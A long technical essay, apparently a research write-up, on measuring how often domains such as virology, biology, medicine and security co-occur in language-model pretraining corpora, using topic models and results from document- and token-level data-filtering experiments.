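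Whether these accidental neighbors matter depends on attention, the mechanism that lets a network use earlier tokens to predict the next one. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), a paper on health records, separates the choice of which documents share a window from the choice of whether attention can cross between them. The Beam developers pack unrelated documents together but block attention between them. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) does the same, because packing otherwise creates artificial long-range dependencies between unrelated texts.

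*Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) tested how much neighboring documents contribute to the effect of packing. Models trained on packed documents needed to process more documents before converging. When the researchers blocked attention between documents and matched the number of documents per batch, training on packed pairs took about as many steps as training on single documents. In that experiment, at least, sharing a window seems to have mattered only because the model could attend across documents.

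An analyst can ignore the windows' accidental mixtures if the developer blocks attention between documents. Otherwise, counting windows is useful too, and the formula above may not hold because some developers deliberately put related documents together. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that blocking attention worked best for ordinary data, but allowing it helped when neighboring documents were related.

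Long documents have the opposite problem, because they can contain two domains that never appear in the same window. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) describes a web corpus whose median document has 244 tokens and a books corpus whose median has 77,297. Windows of 8,192 tokens split *Moby-Dick* into 35 fragments. The Beam developers also shuffle the pieces of long documents so that consecutive pieces don't dominate several batches in a row. A textbook with virology in chapter 2 and chemistry in chapter 30 counts as a mixed document, but the network processes those chapters as separate texts.

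*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measured the size of this effect for pairs of terms, such as the subject and object of a fact. It compared how often two terms shared a training sequence of the OLMo model with how often they shared a whole document. The best-fit line had a slope of 0.94, meaning the sequence counts were about 6% lower. The gap could be larger for domains, because the subject and object of a fact often appear in the same sentence, while two domains may be chapters apart.

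Document length can also raise the lift between unrelated domains. Suppose half the documents in a corpus are too short to contain either of two domains, and the domains are independent among the rest. Their lift across the whole corpus is then 2. Calculating lift separately for short and long documents would reveal the effect of length.

Websites are usually too large a unit for measuring co-occurrence. A university's site may cover virology and computer security in departments that never mention each other, and a network doesn't process the site as one text. Single tokens are too small, since few identify a domain without context; "protein", for example, can appear in several. For most purposes, I'd count co-occurrence within passages and documents, and also within context windows when the model can attend across documents.

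### Reading published figures

The published statistics for large labeled corpora mostly don't measure how often domains appear together. Wettig and colleagues, for example, give each page a single topic, so every pair of topics in their corpus has a joint frequency of zero, regardless of what the pages contain.

That rule can give misleading results. In the invented corpus, 90% of virology documents also contain biology. If all 900 mixed documents are labelled as virology, the corpus has 19,100 biology documents, 1,000 virology documents and no overlap. Lift is then 0, which suggests that the domains appear together less often than chance would predict, while NMI is 0.0004, which suggests that they are independent.

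Wettig and colleagues report a normalized mutual information (NMI) of about 0.10 between topic and format, so knowing that a page is a tutorial, for example, gives little information about whether its subject is food or software. They wanted to know whether they could choose the proportions of topics and formats separately, and the low value supports that. It can't show whether biology and chemistry are independent, because their scheme puts both in the same topic. Strong links between particular categories can also occur despite a low overall NMI. Most of the normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) values between individual topics and formats are close to zero, but Software Development and Documentation are a clear exception.

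The average NMI in *Essential-Web v1.0* also does not measure how often subjects appear together. The team gave each document twelve types of label, including subject, page type, reasoning depth and education level, and calculated NMI between pairs of these types to check that each added new information. The average for the teacher model was 0.079 on the random test set and 0.083 on the science and technology set. These averages would be low even if every chemistry page also contained biology, because the calculation used only each document's primary label and never compared one subject with another.

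An analyst needs a table with subjects along both sides and the number of shared documents in each cell. Searches up to December 2026 found no published table like this for biology, chemistry, virology and security in web text. The closest work uses other kinds of text. *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling* (2025) counts how often topics appear in the same scientific article. A language model labels each abstract as a whole and then labels its segments independently, so one abstract can have several topics. *Predicting Topic (Co-)Occurrence Using Topic Networks Built from the Project Gutenberg Corpus* (Verma and Mehler) builds networks of topics that occur together in books. Neither paper gives a good estimate for blogs, product pages and forums.

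An analyst could make a first estimate of how often domains appear together from Essential-Web's secondary labels. The *Essential-Web* dataset card lists these in a separate field from the primary codes, so the analyst could shorten both to two digits and count the documents that have each pair, such as chemistry and biology. With those counts, the total for each code and the total number of documents, the analyst could calculate how many documents have both codes in a pair, only the first, only the second, or neither.

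The paper's only figure resembling such a count comes from a filter for medical text, which keeps 235 million documents, about 1% of the corpus, whose codes pair medicine with a science. But the filter's list of sciences includes medicine itself, so a document with two different medical codes also qualifies. The filter then removes many documents for their page type, reasoning or accuracy. The figure could therefore be higher or lower than the true number of documents that combine medicine with another science, and it can't be converted into a lift without the total number of medical documents.

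A table built from secondary labels would also need a different baseline, because each document can have at most two codes. If there were 100 equally common codes and every document received two at random, the lift between any two codes would be about 0.5, and lower still if some documents had only one code. An analyst who expected a lift of 1 would wrongly conclude that subjects appear together less often than chance. Shuffling the codes among documents while keeping the number of codes on each document would give a fairer baseline. Labels from separate yes-or-no questions don't have this problem.

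## Using topic models to estimate correlations between domains

A topic model finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents, known as topics, and describes each document as a mixture of them. A page on vaccine manufacturing might be 50% virology, 30% chemistry and 20% business. A yes-or-no label could record that the page contains chemistry, but not how much, and an analyst using labels has to choose the list of domains in advance, which a topic model doesn't require. With the topic shares, an analyst can check whether two topics rise and fall together across pages. These correlations are hard to interpret because the shares on a page always add up to 100%, so when one rises, at least one other has to fall.

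### How latent Dirichlet allocation works

Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, introduced the standard topic model, usually shortened to LDA. In LDA, a topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. A virology topic would give "virus" and "infection" high probabilities and "solvent" a low one. The model treats each document as if a simple random procedure had written it:

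1. Draw the document's topic shares, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$, from a Dirichlet distribution (described below).
2. For each word, pick one of the $K$ topics at random, with probabilities equal to the shares.
3. Pick the word itself at random from that topic's list.

People don't write this way, and the procedure ignores word order, but it is useful because software can work backward from the words alone to find the topics and shares that make the real documents most probable. The software starts with random topics, estimates which topic produced each word, uses those estimates to improve the topics, and repeats both steps until little changes. The analyst chooses $K$, the number of topics, beforehand.

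Clustering assigns one topic to a whole document, but LDA assigns a topic to each word, so it can label one page as both virology and chemistry. The same word can also belong to several topics. In a 50-topic model from *Learning Concept Hierarchies through Probabilistic Topic Modeling* (2016), "virus" appears in a topic with "software", "microsoft" and "security". Unlike a keyword list, LDA can use the rest of the document to distinguish computer viruses from biological ones.

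### Why LDA's prior can't link two topics

The Dirichlet distribution is LDA's prior, meaning its assumption about the shares before it sees a document's words. It has one positive setting, $\alpha_i$, for each topic:

$$p(\theta) \propto \theta_1^{\alpha_1 - 1}\,\theta_2^{\alpha_2 - 1} \cdots \theta_K^{\alpha_K - 1}$$

A topic's average share, $m_i$, is its own $\alpha_i$ divided by the sum of all of them. No setting describes a pair of topics. Blei and Lafferty (2007), in *A Correlated Topic Model of Science*, explain the consequence. One way to produce Dirichlet shares is to draw a separate, independent amount for each topic and divide by the total. The amounts are unrelated, and the division adds a slight negative correlation, which depends only on the average shares:

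$$\text{corr}(\theta_i, \theta_j) = -\sqrt{\frac{m_i\, m_j}{(1-m_i)(1-m_j)}}$$

If virology averages 1% of a page and general biology 5%, their correlation is −0.02, and no settings with those averages can make it positive.

The topic shares that LDA estimates from real documents can still be positively correlated, because the words in a long document outweigh the prior. On short pages the prior has more influence and hides some of the correlation. LDA may also merge two subjects that often appear together into one topic, so the correlation between them can't be measured.

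### The correlated topic model

Blei and Lafferty changed only the step that draws the shares. Their model draws a score $\eta_i$ for every topic from a multivariate normal distribution, then converts the scores into shares:

$$\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma), \qquad \theta_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

This combination is the logistic-normal distribution, which statisticians first used for data such as the proportions of minerals in rock samples. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has an entry for every pair of topics. A positive entry for virology and biology means that pages with a high virology score tend to have a high biology score. The logistic-normal makes the model harder to fit, because it doesn't allow the algebraic shortcuts that the Dirichlet distribution does.

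Blei and Lafferty fitted both models to 1,452 articles that the journal *Science* published in 1960, and tested them on articles left out of the fitting. LDA did best with about 30 topics and the correlated model with about 90, and the correlated model did better at every number of topics they tried. They also measured how well each model predicted the rest of an article from part of it. Given only a few words, the correlated model had a perplexity (the number of equally likely words that would be as hard to predict) nearly 200 lower than LDA's, a reduction of about 10%. It did better because words from one topic also raised the probability of words from related topics. This is good evidence that correlations between topics in *Science* are real, though it doesn't show that the estimate for any particular pair is accurate.

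They then fitted 100 topics to 16,351 articles from 1990 to 1999 and drew a graph that links two topics only if each helps predict the other after accounting for all the remaining topics. If virology and chemistry appear together only because both appear on medical pages, such a graph should link each to medicine but not to each other.

The topics in the graph are quite specific. *Modeling Science* (Blei, 2008), a set of lecture slides, shows one with "virus", "hiv", "aids" and "infection", and others for bacteria and their hosts, patients and treatments, chemical reactions, enzymes, and computers. So biology, medicine, chemistry and computing do form separate topics in a scientific journal. But biology is spread over more than a dozen topics, and the virus topic seems to be mostly about HIV. To estimate a correlation between biology and chemistry, an analyst would need to decide which topics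 belong to each domain and add up their shares on each page.

### Shares that have to sum to one

Two subjects' shares of a page's text can be negatively correlated even when the subjects are unrelated. The four invented pages below cover every combination of 100 or 400 words of biology with 100 or 400 words of chemistry, and each page also has 400 words about other things.

| Page | Biology words | Chemistry words | Other words | Biology share | Chemistry share | Other share |
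|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 400 | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| B | 400 | 100 | 400 | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| C | 100 | 400 | 400 | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| D | 400 | 400 | 400 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The amounts of biology and chemistry have a correlation of exactly 0, but their shares have a correlation of −0.58. Each also has a correlation of −0.46 with the share of other words. Some negative correlation is unavoidable, because a topic's covariances with all the other topics must cancel out its own variance:

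$$\sum_{j \neq i} \text{cov}(\theta_i, \theta_j) = -\text{var}(\theta_i)$$

The effect can reverse the sign of a real association. If the corpus has two copies each of pages A and D, the correlation between the amounts of biology and chemistry is 0.33, but the correlation between their shares is −0.32.

Log-ratios remove the effect in this example. The analyst divides the biology and chemistry shares by the share of other words, which cancels the page's total length, and then takes logarithms. For biology, the log-ratio is $\log(100/400) = -1.39$ on pages A and C and $\log(400/400) = 0$ on pages B and D. The correlation between the biology and chemistry log-ratios is 0 for the original four pages and 0.33 for the six, the same as the correlation between the amounts in both cases.

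This works so well only because every page has the same number of other words. If that number also varied independently between 100 and 400, the log-ratios would have a correlation of 0.5, because they would share a changing denominator. The geometric mean of all the page's shares is a steadier denominator. With 100 independent topics that vary equally, dividing by it leaves a correlation of only about −0.01. The scores in the correlated topic model need a similar adjustment, because adding the same number to every score on a page leaves the page's shares unchanged. Before calculating correlations, we can subtract the page's average score from each of its scores.

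The sum-to-one effect is often small across a whole web corpus, as the −0.02 for virology and biology suggests. It becomes large when the analysis covers only biomedical pages, where three or four subjects fill most of each page.

Log-ratios work poorly for rare domains. On a 600-word page, virology shares of 0.01% and 0.1% both amount to less than one word, but their logarithms differ as much as those of 5% and 50%. Most pages contain no virology, so much of the variation in its log-ratio is noise. It's probably better to count a rare domain as present when its share exceeds some threshold, such as 5%, and return to the four counts. Those counts are needed anyway, because the logistic-normal distribution gives every combination of shares some probability and so can't show that a combination never occurs.

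### Topic models of web corpora

Published topic models of web text mostly describe what a corpus contains, and don't estimate correlations. In *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora*, Sharoff (2020) fitted 100-topic LDA models to three collections: OpenWebText (8.7 million pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted), ukWac (2.5 million pages from British websites), and a version of Wikipedia (2.5 million articles). The models needed only modest computing power. Finding the topics in OpenWebText's 9 billion words took 18 hours on one 24-core machine, after less than 10 hours spent choosing keywords.

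Sharoff lists the ten largest topics in each collection. Music, finance and sport are prominent in all three, and OpenWebText has three large topics about current politics. The closest topic to biology is one in Wikipedia on species and habitats, with 4.35% of the text. OpenWebText has a technology topic, but its top words include "companies", "industry" and "product", so it isn't purely about computing. None of the lists includes a topic on medicine, chemistry or security. They could be among the other 90 topics in each collection, which in Wikipedia make up about half the text and average about 0.5% each.

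*The Pile* (2021), which documents a training dataset of about 800 gigabytes, used a separate topic model with only 16 topics for each of the dataset's components. The topics for the Common Crawl component covered politics, education, sports and entertainment, but largely left out programming, logic, physics and law. Because the topics don't match across components, an analyst couldn't use them to calculate correlations for the whole dataset.

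*Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models* (Peng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest analysis, which applied a method called DataWeave to the 591 million documents in the SlimPajama corpus. The team embedded each document and used k-means to form 10,000 clusters, averaging about 59,000 documents each. GPT-4o summarized each cluster from ten of its documents. The team then combined the clusters into 300 groups, and GPT-4o named each group from a sample of its summaries and merged the 300 names into 12 final topics.

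Technology makes up 17.55% of the corpus, Health 7.04% and Science 5.73%. Computing and medicine roughly match the Technology and Health topics, but biology and chemistry have no topics of their own. Virology might have its own clusters among the 10,000, but it isn't one of the 12 topics. Like the embedding clusters in WebOrganizer, DataWeave gives each document a single topic, so it can't measure co-occurrence. Peng and colleagues compared DataWeave's topics with GPT-4o's ranking of topics for the same documents. The DataWeave topic was the one GPT-4o ranked first 57% of the time and was among its top three 81% of the time. Some of the gap between those figures probably comes from documents that cover several subjects. Peng and colleagues plan to allow more than one topic per document in future work.

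| Study | Text | Topics | Biology | Medicine | Chemistry | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blei and Lafferty | *Science* articles | 100 | Many topics | Separate | Several topics | Separate |
| Sharoff | Web pages and Wikipedia | 100 per collection, ten largest listed | Species topic in Wikipedia | Not listed | Not listed | Mixed with business |
| Peng and colleagues | SlimPajama | 12 | Not separate | Health | Not separate | Technology |

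As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a correlated or hierarchical topic model of a web-scale pretraining corpus. In the closest recent work, Verma and Mehler used their networks of book topics to predict which topics would later appear together. Their predictions scored above 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so topic pairings in literature are fairly stable over time.

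Many newer topic models use embeddings from language models, and an analyst should be careful about using them to measure co-occurrence. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (Xiao, Álvarez and Breitling, 2026) distinguishes words with similar meanings, such as "virus" and "bacterium", from words that are related, such as "virus" and "vaccine". LDA builds topics from words that occur together, so its topics tend to reflect relatedness. Embeddings can group words with similar meanings even if those words rarely appear in the same document.

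### Whether virology gets its own topic

A model with 12 or 16 topics for the whole web has no separate topic for virology, so it can't be used to estimate how virology correlates with other domains. A model with too many topics may split virology into HIV, influenza and plant viruses, which may rarely appear on the same page even though they belong to the same domain. Adding up the three topics' shares of each page before calculating correlations avoids this problem.

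The usual ways of choosing the number of topics are inadequate here. One is to test how well each model predicts new documents, but virology is too small a part of the web to affect the result much. Another is coherence, which measures how closely a topic's top words are related. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) tested LDA on documents with known topics and found that a model with too few topics could still have high coherence, because it combined related terms into broader groups. A topic containing "virus", "cell", "protein" and "enzyme" would look coherent but hide the correlations the analyst wants to measure.

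A better check uses a few hundred pages that a person has confirmed are about virology, and a similar set for each neighboring domain. The analyst fits models with, say, 50, 100, 200 and 400 topics, and looks in each for a topic that takes up much of the virology pages and little of the others. If a model has no such topic, the analyst can't use it to estimate correlations for virology. If several models have one, the analyst should report the correlations from all of them.

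### Rare domains absorbed by common ones

Even with enough topics, LDA may not give a rare domain its own topic. *A high-reproducibility and high-accuracy method for automated topic classification* (2014) demonstrates this with ten-word documents in English, French and Spanish, using a 20-word vocabulary for each language. Each language should be one topic. Once English makes up more than about 94% of the documents, a model that splits English in two and merges French with Spanish fits better than the correct one. The algorithm also failed to find the correct topics when the proportion of English was somewhat lower.

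That threshold applies to a tiny vocabulary and very short documents, and real pages give a model more information. But a domain on 0.1% of pages is much rarer than French or Spanish in the example. Human choices can add to the problem. DataWeave instructed GPT-4o to make the 12 final topics as equal in size as possible, which favors merging small subjects into larger ones.

One remedy is to fit the topics on a sample with many extra science pages, so that virology is no longer rare. The analyst then keeps those topics fixed and estimates their shares on an ordinary random sample. The correlations must come from the random sample, since the extra pages would distort them.

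An analyst can test whether a topic model has absorbed virology into a broader topic by joining passages from known domains in fixed proportions, such as 70% virology and 30% chemistry, and checking what shares the model returns. A result of 95% "biomedicine" would show that the model can't separate the two. If the model has a security topic but no virology topic, it may also assign "virus" on a medical page to security, creating a false link between medicine and security. The analyst can find this error by reading pages with high shares of both.

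### Differences between runs

Fitting a topic model starts from random values and stops at the best solution nearby, which may not be the best overall, so two runs on the same text can produce different topics. Small changes to the text also affect the results. *Topic Modelling of Empirical Text Corpora* (2018) compared LDA with principal component analysis, an older way to summarize word counts, by changing the documents and the number of topics. The mildest change to the LDA model affected its results more than the most drastic change affected those of principal component analysis.

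An analyst should therefore fit the model perhaps ten times with different random starts, and again on different halves of the corpus. Topics have no fixed order, so the analyst has to match them between runs by comparing their word probabilities. One measure for this is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Sharoff suggests for comparing topics between corpora. The analyst should then publish the range of correlations for each pair of domains. If the correlation between virology and chemistry ranges from −0.1 to 0.4, even its sign is uncertain.

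Different runs can agree on a wrong estimate. In the tests with known topics, *Repeatability is not recovery* found that LDA was generally more consistent than accurate. LDA also identified a topic's main words more accurately than it estimated the full set of word probabilities, so the shares can be wrong even when the top words look sensible.

An analyst can test the accuracy of these estimates by setting the correlation between the virology and chemistry scores in the fitted correlated topic model to a known value, such as 0.5, and generating artificial documents from it. The documents should be as short as real web pages, and virology should be as rare as it is on the web. If a new model fitted to these documents gives a correlation near 0.1, the method is too weak to detect an association of that size, and a low correlation in the actual corpus wouldn't be evidence that the domains are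 independent.

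## Finding one domain inside documents about another

An article about traveling in the tropics might have 1,500 words on hotels and buses and 60 words on how mosquitoes spread dengue. A document label would classify it as travel. A topic model might assign 4% of the article to virology, which is below a 5% threshold for counting the domain as present. A language model would still train on all 60 words, and a corpus could hold many such passages in documents that no labeling scheme would file under virology.

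A language model can learn from even short stretches of embedded text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early model that learned basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted French phrases.

### How much medical text document labels miss

Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text is embedded in the documents of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for their educational value. A classifier that labels every token found no medical tokens in about 23% of documents and more than 10% medical tokens in 37%. A separate classifier for whole documents flagged only 18% as medical, and only about half the tokens in those documents were medical.

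In a corpus of 100 documents of equal length, the 18 flagged documents would contain nine documents' worth of medical text and nine of other text. At least 19 unflagged documents would be more than 10% medical, and together they would hold at least another 1.9 documents' worth of medical text. A filter that deleted the flagged documents would therefore leave at least 17% of the medical text in the corpus, and it would remove one token of other text for every medical token.

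The 23% figure is less reliable than the others. If a token classifier mislabels 0.1% of nonmedical tokens as medical, it will flag at least one token in 57% of 840-token pages that contain no medicine. Rathi and Radford chose FineWeb-Edu because it has more biomedical text than the ordinary web, so these shares would probably be lower in a general crawl.

A measure that takes less compute is the share of a document's characters that belong to medical terms. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, used this density to choose French web pages for training medical language models. A classifier had already labeled all the pages as medical, but some were product pages or wellness articles that mentioned medical terms only in passing. Selecting pages with a density of at least 0.1 produced better models than selecting pages labeled biomedical or clinical. But the measure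 misses medical sentences written in plain words.

### Using filtering to measure mixing

Filtering experiments can show indirectly whether domains share documents. The experimenter deletes every document that seems to contain the forget domain, trains a network on the rest, and tests it on an adjacent domain. If deleting medical documents makes the network worse at biology, those documents must have contained biology that the network would otherwise have learned.

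However, biology performance can drop only slightly even when the two domains often share documents. The biology on the deleted pages may also appear on thousands of pages without any medicine, where the network can learn it. The size of the drop depends on how many documents contain only biology, as well as how many contain both.

A large drop in biology performance after filtering out medical documents is also ambiguous. The filter may have removed documents that mix the two domains, or it may have removed pure biology documents by mistake. Medical text may also help a network learn biology even when the two never share a document, because they use many of the same concepts. Comparing document filtering with token filtering helps distinguish these explanations, because a token filter can remove a paragraph on dengue from a travel article and leave the rest.

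### Medicine as the forget domain

Rathi and Radford used medicine as the forget domain and biology as the adjacent domain. Medicine stood in for dangerous abilities because their models were too small to have any worth measuring. Their definition of medicine covers clinical information, drugs, medical devices, human physiology, immunology and virology. It excludes epidemiology, public health, and nonmedical biochemistry and genetics.

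They also counted virology as medicine in their tests, one of which includes the virology questions from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exams. Losing virology knowledge therefore counts as a success, and the experiment can't show whether virology separates from medicine. This choice probably also makes biology look easier to protect. They tested biology on research papers from bioRxiv after removing medical documents and then medical tokens, which by their definition include virology. If filtering damaged the model's knowledge of how viruses use cells, this test would mostly not detect it.

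To label tokens, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents another network's internal activity as a few active features out of thousands. Many of these features respond to a recognizable subject. The team chose an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, made for Google's Gemma 2 9B. They used language models to describe each feature and pick out the medical ones, then discarded those with poorly fitting descriptions, which left 600.

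A token counted as medical if at least two of these features activated on it at least four standard deviations above their average. The label then spread to any neighboring token that activated at least one medical feature, and this repeated until no more tokens qualified. This labeled the whole phrase "insert the catheter" as medical, whereas a keyword list would catch only "catheter".

The team distilled these labels into a cheaper classifier, trained on 8.2 million tokens. It reads text in both directions, because the words that show whether "virus" belongs to virology or computer security may come after it. Its F1 score was 0.894 on web pages. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are correct, with recall, the share of correct items that the classifier flags:

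$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The team then tried two ways of filtering tokens. With loss masking, the paragraph on dengue stays in the network's input, but predictions of those words don't count toward the training loss. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the words never reach the network. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent but lets the network learn something about medical words from their context.

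### Less biology lost for the same loss of medicine

The most useful result for measuring mixing comes from models with 521 million parameters. Rathi and Radford varied how strict the document and token classifiers were, so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a new model at each setting. Among models that were equally bad at predicting medical text, those trained with token filtering consistently had a lower loss on biology than those trained with document filtering. We would expect this if medical documents also contain biology that a network can learn from.

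The team also trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how far filtering set back their learning of medicine:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{compute used to train the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss}}$$

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. This means that after token removal, the model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. The 7,000-fold figure is uncertain because it appears to require extending the trend below the smallest model. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with training data growing in proportion, so the smallest used roughly one nine-hundredth of the compute of the largest.

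The gap between 7,000 and 30 shows how much medicine a model can still learn after document filtering. It doesn't measure how much biology the model loses, and the two filters removed different amounts of text. On multiple-choice exams, the largest models trained with either filter scored near chance on two sets of medical questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores but didn't affect their scores in other sciences or nonscience subjects.

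Glarou and Jaggi ran both kinds of filter on the same corpus as baselines for their own method. They measured how much each raised the loss on correct answers to exam questions, compared with no filtering.

| Model parameters | Document filter, medicine | Document filter, biology | Token removal, medicine | Token removal, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +0.49 | +2.39 | +0.80 |
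| 224 million | +1.24 | +0.30 | +2.47 | +0.61 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +0.40 | +2.61 | +0.72 |
| 1,030 million | +1.27 | +0.44 | +3.04 | +1.01 |

Token removal did about twice as much damage to medicine as the document filter did, even though at the three smaller model sizes it removed 15% of tokens and the document filter removed 20%. But it also did about twice as much damage to biology. At each model size, the damage to biology was between about a quarter and a third of the damage to medicine, and this fraction was nearly the same under both filters.

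These results neither contradict Rathi and Radford's nor confirm the advantage of token filtering, because Glarou and Jaggi didn't compare the filters at equal medical loss. To reduce medical performance as much as the token filter did, the document filter would have had to delete more documents, probably including many with less medicine and more text on other subjects. The results also show that removing only medical tokens can reduce biology performance by a fair amount, so the presence of biology and medicine in the same documents can't fully explain why filtering medicine harms biology.

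### The *Deep Ignorance* filter

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested document filtering on larger models, which had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. Their forget domain was biology relevant to biological weapons. They measured knowledge of it with WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

The filter starts with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on the forget domain. It flags any document containing at least two of these terms. The strong version deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of documents from the main training corpus and 9.36% from a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. The weak version treated the main corpus the same way, but used a second classifier to review the flagged documents in the smaller set and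 deleted only 4.96% of that set.

The classifier scores a long document in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores too high. This catches embedded passages, but a whole document can be discarded because of one passage.

In the conference version, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) report a precision of 44% and a recall of 98% for the blocklist alone on a labeled test set. They didn't measure either version of the filter on the actual training text. Over a third of the test documents belonged to the forget domain, and many of the others were general biology papers or web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. Calculating from the published figures gives a flag rate of about 69% for the benign test documents, compared with 8.42% for all documents in the main corpus. On a test set without those web pages, the blocklist's precision was 58%.

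The share of documents removed is a poor measure of how common the forget domain is, because it depends heavily on the filter. When the team used the second classifier for both stages, with a much higher threshold, it removed only 0.94% of the main corpus. If that were close to the true share, only about one in nine of the documents flagged by the blocklist (8.42% of the corpus) would belong to the forget domain.

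The strong filter lowered accuracy from 43% to 35% on a version of WMDP-Bio that leaves out easily guessed questions. On a harder version that doesn't show the model the possible answers, accuracy fell from 36% to 24%, about the level of random guessing.

The effect on adjacent biology is less clear. *Deep Ignorance* tested it with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, leaving out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with WMDP-Bio. The paper plots the biology scores without printing the values, and its claim of no apparent net degradation covers only abilities outside biology. It shows that a crude document filter can leave general abilities mostly intact, but it gives no precise figure for any loss in related science.

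### Mixed documents or a poor classifier

Some of the *Deep Ignorance* filter's deletions were clearly mistakes. It deleted a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament canceled because of COVID-19, a news story about oil prices and the Omicron variant, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. The first two mention a disease but teach almost no virology, and the third doesn't mention a disease. These deletions reflect the classifier's errors, so they don't show how often virology appears in documents about sport, finance or computing.

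An experimenter can estimate how much a classifier's mistakes damage benign knowledge by improving the classifier while still deleting whole documents. If the damage disappears, the mistakes caused it. If some damage remains however good the classifier gets, mixed documents are a more likely cause.

O'Brien and colleagues came close to this test. The unfiltered model scored 44.9% on all of MMLU, and using the blocklist alone throughout training lowered this to 43.2%. Adding the second classifier in both stages raised the score to 43.9%, and adding it only in the final stage raised it to 44.8%. This suggests that false positives caused much of the loss, but the differences are small. In the final-stage version, the team also replaced the deleted documents with others that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had approved. These contained a lot of science, which might have raised the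 score by itself.

The opposite comparison keeps classifier quality roughly constant and changes the unit of text. Rathi and Radford built their document and token classifiers on the same underlying model and trained them on the same 128,000 documents. The document classifier was more accurate, with an F1 of 0.941 against 0.894 for the token classifier, but it was the worse filter. A poor document classifier therefore seems unlikely to explain the extra loss of biology. The comparison isn't exact, because classifying a whole document is a different task from classifying a token, and the ground-truth labels came from different methods.

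Rathi and Radford also tested how classifier errors affect token filtering by randomly flipping some of the labels. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. When they compared several token classifiers that each removed 20% of tokens, the more accurate ones made better filters. If the amount removed had varied, a classifier might have looked better simply because it removed more tokens.

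These results suggest that the damage from a single filter is an unreliable measure of how mixed the domains are. To measure mixing this way, an analyst needs at least two classifiers of different quality, both document and token filtering, and a comparison at equal loss on the forget domain. Deleting the same amount of text at random would also help show how much of the damage comes from having less training data.

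### Separable within a document

Half the text in documents flagged as medical isn't medical, but much of it can be separated from the medical text at the token level. In Rathi and Radford's sweep, removing medical tokens hurt biology less than removing whole documents did, at the same loss of medicine. If medical and biological knowledge were thoroughly interwoven sentence by sentence, the two methods should have hurt biology about equally. An analyst who counts only documents may therefore overestimate how hard it is for a network to separate two domains.

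Training a classifier to separate domains within documents may still require documents that differ in how much of each domain they contain. Rathi and Radford trained one token classifier by giving every token the label of its whole document, and it was only slightly worse than a classifier trained on token labels. This probably worked because medical and biological words each also appear in documents with little of the other domain. If the two domains always appeared in the same documents, the classifier could not learn from document labels which words belonged to which domain.

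Some mixing remains even at the token level. The sentence "the virus enters the cell by binding to a protein on its surface" is both virology and general biology, and dividing up its words would not separate the two. A filter with one yes-or-no label per token has to assign the whole sentence to one field or the other. This may partly explain why removing tokens made Glarou and Jaggi's models worse at biology, though medical text could also have helped those models learn biology in less direct ways.

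The problem is likely to be worse for virology than for medicine as a whole, since all virology is biology, while medicine includes a good deal about devices, drugs and treatment. Neither Rathi and Radford nor O'Brien and colleagues can settle this, because both treated virology as something to remove and left it out of their biology tests. To test this directly, researchers could label each token separately for virology and for general biology, then train one model without the tokens labeled only as virology and another without any virology tokens, and compare how well the two answer questions about cells, proteins and immune systems.

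## Predicting separate units from the range of domain combinations

A network might use the same neurons for virology and general biology even if a filter can tell them apart, or separate neurons even though most virology pages contain biology. The most precise theory of which arrangement is better for a network comes from neuroscience, where researchers study why some brain cells respond to one thing, such as an animal's position, and others to several. In this theory, neural activity carries a penalty, and the better arrangement is the one with the smallest penalty.

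In this theory, a source is a quantity that varies across the data and that the network must represent. Here each domain is a source, with a value of 1 on pages that contain it and 0 on pages that don't.

### Independent sources

In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) studied neurons under two constraints. A neuron's activity can't be negative, because it represents a firing rate. Activity also uses energy, which they measured as average squared activity. Each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the sources plus a constant, called a bias, that keeps the activity from falling below zero.

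Suppose the sources are independent, and each has a mean of 0, a variance of $\sigma^2$ and a range from $-a$ to $a$. With the smallest biases that keep every neuron above zero, the total energy is:

$$E = \left(1 + \frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}\right)C + a^2 \sum_j \sum_{k \neq l} |M_{jk}|\,|M_{jl}|$$

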